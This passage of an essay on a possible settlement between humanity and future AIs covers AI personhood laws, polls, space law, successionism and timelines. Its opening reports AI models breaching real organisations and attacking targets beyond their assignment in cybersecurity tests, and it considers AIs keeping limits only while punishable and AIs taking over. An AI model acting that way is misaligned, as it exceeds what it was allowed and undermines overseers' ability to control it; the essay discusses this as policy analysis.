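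Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly. In September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a version of OpenAI's newest model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model.

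These cases show that an AI can pursue a goal beyond the limits people meant to set, and that a more capable model doesn't necessarily keep to those limits better. The Hugging Face attack also counts against the hope that AIs will automatically restrain one another, since hundreds cooperated in it. About 500 agents did not join, but that alone doesn't show they objected.

The incidents are weaker evidence about whether later AIs would honour an agreement with humanity, because the agents had not promised anything. They were also in hacking tests, and in the British test OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. Developers may also learn from these failures and train later systems to respect limits more reliably.

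But good behaviour in future tests would not be conclusive either, because an AI might keep to its limits only while humans could still punish it. It would be more reassuring if AIs had often kept promises to their own disadvantage when they believed they could break them unnoticed. Even then, the temptations would have been fairly small, and no test can offer an AI the whole Earth.

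## Could people alive now agree to such a settlement in time?

People have to make an agreement before AIs can keep or break it. No government appears to have proposed a settlement of this kind, and it isn't obvious who could sign one on humanity's behalf. Some developers also think there are only a few years left to try.

### Who would have to agree?

The leaders of a few AI companies could decide the matter for everyone, even if they didn't intend to, by building a superintelligence that takes over. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, published in 2023, a handful of chief executives had already decided on everyone's behalf that superintelligent systems should exist, and the public debate was only about how to control them. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably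 require force or trickery.

A superintelligence might leave people no chance to regulate it after seeing what it does. People had that chance with the printing press and the internet, which developers could cite to argue that inventors have never needed the world's permission. The risk is also unusually large. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10 per cent, though he considers the risk from present models low. On that estimate, with 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is more than 800 million lives. Developers may accept such a risk for themselves, but nearly everyone else who bears it has had no say.

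Unanimous consent is impossible. If 99.9 per cent of people agreed to a settlement, 8 million would still refuse. But different parts of a settlement need different kinds of consent. A majority can't legitimately vote to end someone's life, and it would need an extraordinary reason to stop anyone having children, so a settlement should guarantee levels 1 and 2 to everyone. How a territory is run can be decided by a majority of the people there. An ordinary treaty between governments might be enough to decide what happens in distant galaxies, since that hardly affects anyone now alive. A settlement that includes a reserve therefore needs much less consent than total replacement, which would need the agreement of everyone who wants human descendants.

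Successionists can reply that nobody consults future or digital beings either. Kulveit argues that people now alive have no right to decide on extinction for all potential future humans. By the same reasoning, people who ban digital minds decide for every digital mind that might have lived. Neither potential humans nor potential digital minds can complain if they never exist, so the argument from potential beings doesn't favour either side. Kulveit also appeals to past generations, who struggled and sacrificed so that humanity could continue. But many of them would have been appalled by religious freedom or votes for women, so their wishes can't decide the question.

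People can still choose which options to leave open for those who come to exist. If humans keep control for now, they can create digital minds later, whereas it would be very hard to bring humanity back. The successionists' reply is therefore a reason against permanent human rule over other minds, but it doesn't justify letting a few companies make an irreversible decision this decade.

### What does the public want?

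Polls have found that most American voters oppose superintelligence since at least 2023. In September of that year, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and 63 per cent of voters said regulation should aim to prevent it. Three years later, Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban systems that surpass human cognition and can resist being shut down. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

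Few people want to stop AI altogether, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov interviewed for CBS on 16–18 September 2026 thought AI should be stopped completely, and that most thought the United States needed it to compete. The two results are compatible, because someone can want better medical software without wanting a superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from the following month, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

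Pollsters have mostly asked whether AI will replace humans, not whether that would be good. In October 2026, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9 per cent of respondents to a 2023 survey agreed that AI was "likely to cause human extinction". The drop doesn't show that people have become less worried, because respondents to the earlier survey had to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them.

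Answers about rights for AIs depend heavily on the options:

- **Tool or rights.** A poll of 2,585 people on 1–4 June 2026 asked whether AI should always be a tool under human control or whether advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The Lion's *Poll* reports that 77 per cent of registered voters chose the tool and 11 per cent chose rights. Among people aged 18 to 29, 21 per cent chose rights.
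- **Limited rights.** Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* describes a September 2025 survey that offered a middle option. Some 38 per cent wanted limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 34 per cent wanted none, and 8 per cent wanted rights similar to those of humans. But it had only 353 respondents, all of whom had used AI for emotional support, so they may have been unusually sympathetic.
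- **Basic protections.** In the 2023 survey, people tended to agree that sentient AIs should have basic protections, but disagreed with stronger statements, such as that they would consider joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of AIs.

None of these surveys included a question about a compromise. Pollsters could ask whether people would let conscious AIs settle other stars if humans were sure to keep the solar system. Someone who wants AI under human control might be thinking of their job, their country or the whole universe, and only the last would rule out this compromise. The surveys also cover only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people a settlement would affect.

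### Laws against AI personhood

Several US states have already decided that AIs can't be legal persons. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. Tennessee's governor signed one in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022, of which four have passed.

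The bills vary in scope. Idaho's law, reprinted in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Ohio is considering a bill that would stop AIs from being spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*.

In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their AIs for accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. That aim is sensible, but a state could achieve it by making companies liable for what their AIs do, without deciding whether an AI could ever be a person.

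These laws would hinder Salib and Goldstein's plan to keep the peace through trade, because an AI that can't own property or make contracts can't sue anyone who cheats it. But the laws wouldn't prevent people from setting resources aside for digital minds. Every US state lets people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, even though a pet is not a legal person.

A legislature can repeal its own laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it objects that every such law closes the question permanently. But only humans can vote for repeal, and few now favour rights for AIs.

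Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, have the opposite worry, that AIs will acquire rights indirectly. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, which would in practice give the AI many of the rights of a corporation. Hoel and Aguirre distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because it is convenient. They think today's neural networks are probably not conscious, and they argue that even if these networks were, systems that run as swarms would lack the unified, lasting self that personhood requires. They expect almost any rights for AIs to lead to more, until humans lose power.

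Their fear is reasonable where humans and AIs share one economy and one legal system. A settlement could reduce the danger by letting AIs own property only outside the human territory, though this would also limit trade between humans and AIs.

### Nobody owns the stars

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. More than 110 countries belong to the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. No government can therefore lawfully give AIs the other stars or reserve the rest of the solar system for humans. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

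The treaty is less clear about materials already removed. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they mine from asteroids, and Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. An AI company that took a planet apart might claim that it had mined the planet without appropriating it. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

A stricter treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, would make the natural resources of the Moon and the other planets the common heritage of mankind. It covers only the solar system, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Existing law therefore works as a weak ban on claiming space. This suits a settlement quite well, because nobody yet holds distant resources that a settlement would have to take away.

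### Would successionists bargain?

Kulveit doubts that most successionists reached their view through argument. He thinks it spreads because it relieves distress, which has five sources:

1. People who build AI know why it might be catastrophic, but want to see themselves as good.
2. AI may make human skill and achievement seem pointless, which is sad even if nobody dies.
3. Human extinction is dreadful to think about.
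4. People want to be on the winning side.
5. Technology has usually made life better, so it is uncomfortable to think that this time it won't.

Someone who comes to believe that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs can stop worrying about all five. Kulveit expects the belief to appeal most to people who work on advanced AI or know those who do. He also thinks AIs may spread milder versions of the idea, because chatbots that claim to be conscious and talk about partnership with humans win people's sympathy.

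Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. One reader pointed out that the same method would discredit people who fear extinction, since some of them may enjoy knowing a very important secret. Kulveit set out to explain why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true, though he also calls it false and dangerous. In the discussion, he guessed that careful reasoning plays little part in its spread, and said that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. But Shiller, a philosopher, makes a case for replacement that can't be dismissed as a way to feel better.

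Kulveit also offers no survey showing that successionists were ever distressed. Another reader suspected that most of them assume progress is good and never feel fear. The AI builder whom Teslo quotes only partly fits the theory. He has the fears Kulveit describes and told Teslo that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point", but he doesn't welcome the outcome.

If Kulveit is right, a settlement might appeal to successionists because it would relieve the same distress. AI builders could see themselves as having brought new minds into the universe while keeping humanity safe, a more heroic role than helping to end the species. If he is wrong, successionists will bargain if a reserve requires them to give up little of what they value, as is true for most who want better minds or endless evolution.

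A few remarks suggest that successionists would agree. Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place, and people who find that acceptable need not insist on it. One of Kulveit's readers defended powerful AI as insurance, because he thinks humans will eventually discover an easy way to destroy themselves, while a powerful AI could at least survive and might protect people too. He would give up almost nothing by supporting a reserve. But nobody chose these people to represent successionists, and nobody has the authority to negotiate for the movement. Its supporters in the laboratories often speak anonymously.

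More evidence might not bring the two sides together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Arguments about AI companions depended much more on values and definitions. One guest accepted that such companions reduce loneliness but questioned whether a relationship with a machine achieves what matters.

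The dispute over succession resembles the one about companions. Defenders of humanity can accept that AIs would be happy and still deny that these AIs would be humanity's children. Research could show whether AIs are likely to respect a reserve, but it can't show which kind of descendant people should want, so the two sides would have to bargain over that.

Both sides may be too confident of winning to seek a settlement. The polls encourage defenders of humanity to expect a ban, while rapid progress encourages successionists to expect that AIs will take over regardless. Some of Kulveit's readers have begun to write slogans against successionism, including one that calls it fascism, and others have warned that this could polarise the debate. A successionist who hears only such slogans has little reason to say what compromise they would accept.

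### How much time is there?

Predictions from people in the industry leave very little time to agree on a settlement. Teslo reports from San Francisco in November 2026 that many people expect AIs to begin improving themselves within months. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said many colleagues privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". In July, Musk predicted that humans would lose meaningful control in about ten years.

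Many forecasters expect a longer wait. In a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, expected it in 2047. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has since said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress. It also counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could start designing its successors well before then, so the two sets of predictions conflict less than they appear to.

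Past treaties give a rough idea of how long a settlement would take.

| Agreement | Detailed negotiations began | Opened for signature | Came into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | December 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 |

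Governments seem to find it much easier to agree that nobody may take something yet than to agree on everyone's share. Diplomats finished the Outer Space Treaty quickly, partly because the UN had approved its main principles in 1963 and partly because no country could yet use what it was giving up. The Law of the Sea took more than twenty years, largely because governments disagreed about who should profit from mining the deep seabed, and the United States still hasn't joined.

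If Clark's dates are right, governments might have time to negotiate an agreement like the Outer Space Treaty, but not one that divides up the galaxies. They could negotiate both if the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are right. It makes sense to prepare for the earlier dates, because governments can improve a simple agreement later, whereas one reached after AIs take control may be worthless.

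### Steps that keep options open

The simplest first step is a public promise that everyone now alive can live out their life and have human descendants if they want them. This goes slightly further than the explicit promise in *Sanctuary for Humans*, which covers only people now alive. Companies and governments could make this promise immediately, and AIs would need very few resources to keep it once the early industrial period was over. A company might later break the promise or lose control of its AI, but its employees would have a clear standard to hold it to, and any company that refused to make the promise would have to explain why.

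Governments could also agree not to assign space resources for a fixed period. This follows from Toby Ord's proposal that humanity should reflect before doing anything irreversible. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse listed the governance of space among the problems to prepare for before AI speeds up progress. On Ord's figures, waiting twenty years would reduce the number of galaxies we can reach by only about one part in 250 million. Governments would have to close the gap in the law on space mining and forbid the launch of self-copying machines that could settle other stars. A fixed end date would reassure successionists that the delay wasn't a permanent ban.

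State legislatures could treat personhood the same way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* advises lawmakers to avoid lasting decisions for now, and especially not to declare that AI can't be conscious, since a law can't settle a scientific and philosophical question. States that have already banned AI personhood could add an expiry date to their bans, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence again.

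Hoel and Aguirre recommend building neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would protect digital minds from mistreatment while people don't know which AIs can suffer, and if humans stayed in control, they could still create conscious AIs later. But if AIs built this way took over, they might fill the universe with machines that felt nothing, which both Shiller and Faggella would consider a disaster.

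A pause in AI development would allow more time for all of this, but it would delay medical treatments that some people can't wait for. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Successionists could accept a few years' delay and lose almost nothing, but the ban would deny them nearly everything they want for as long as it lasted. Pollsters asked about the two together, so nobody knows how many of the 68 per cent would be satisfied with the pause alone. President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. If only the United States paused, developers elsewhere might make the decision instead, so a pause would protect a settlement only if China joined it.
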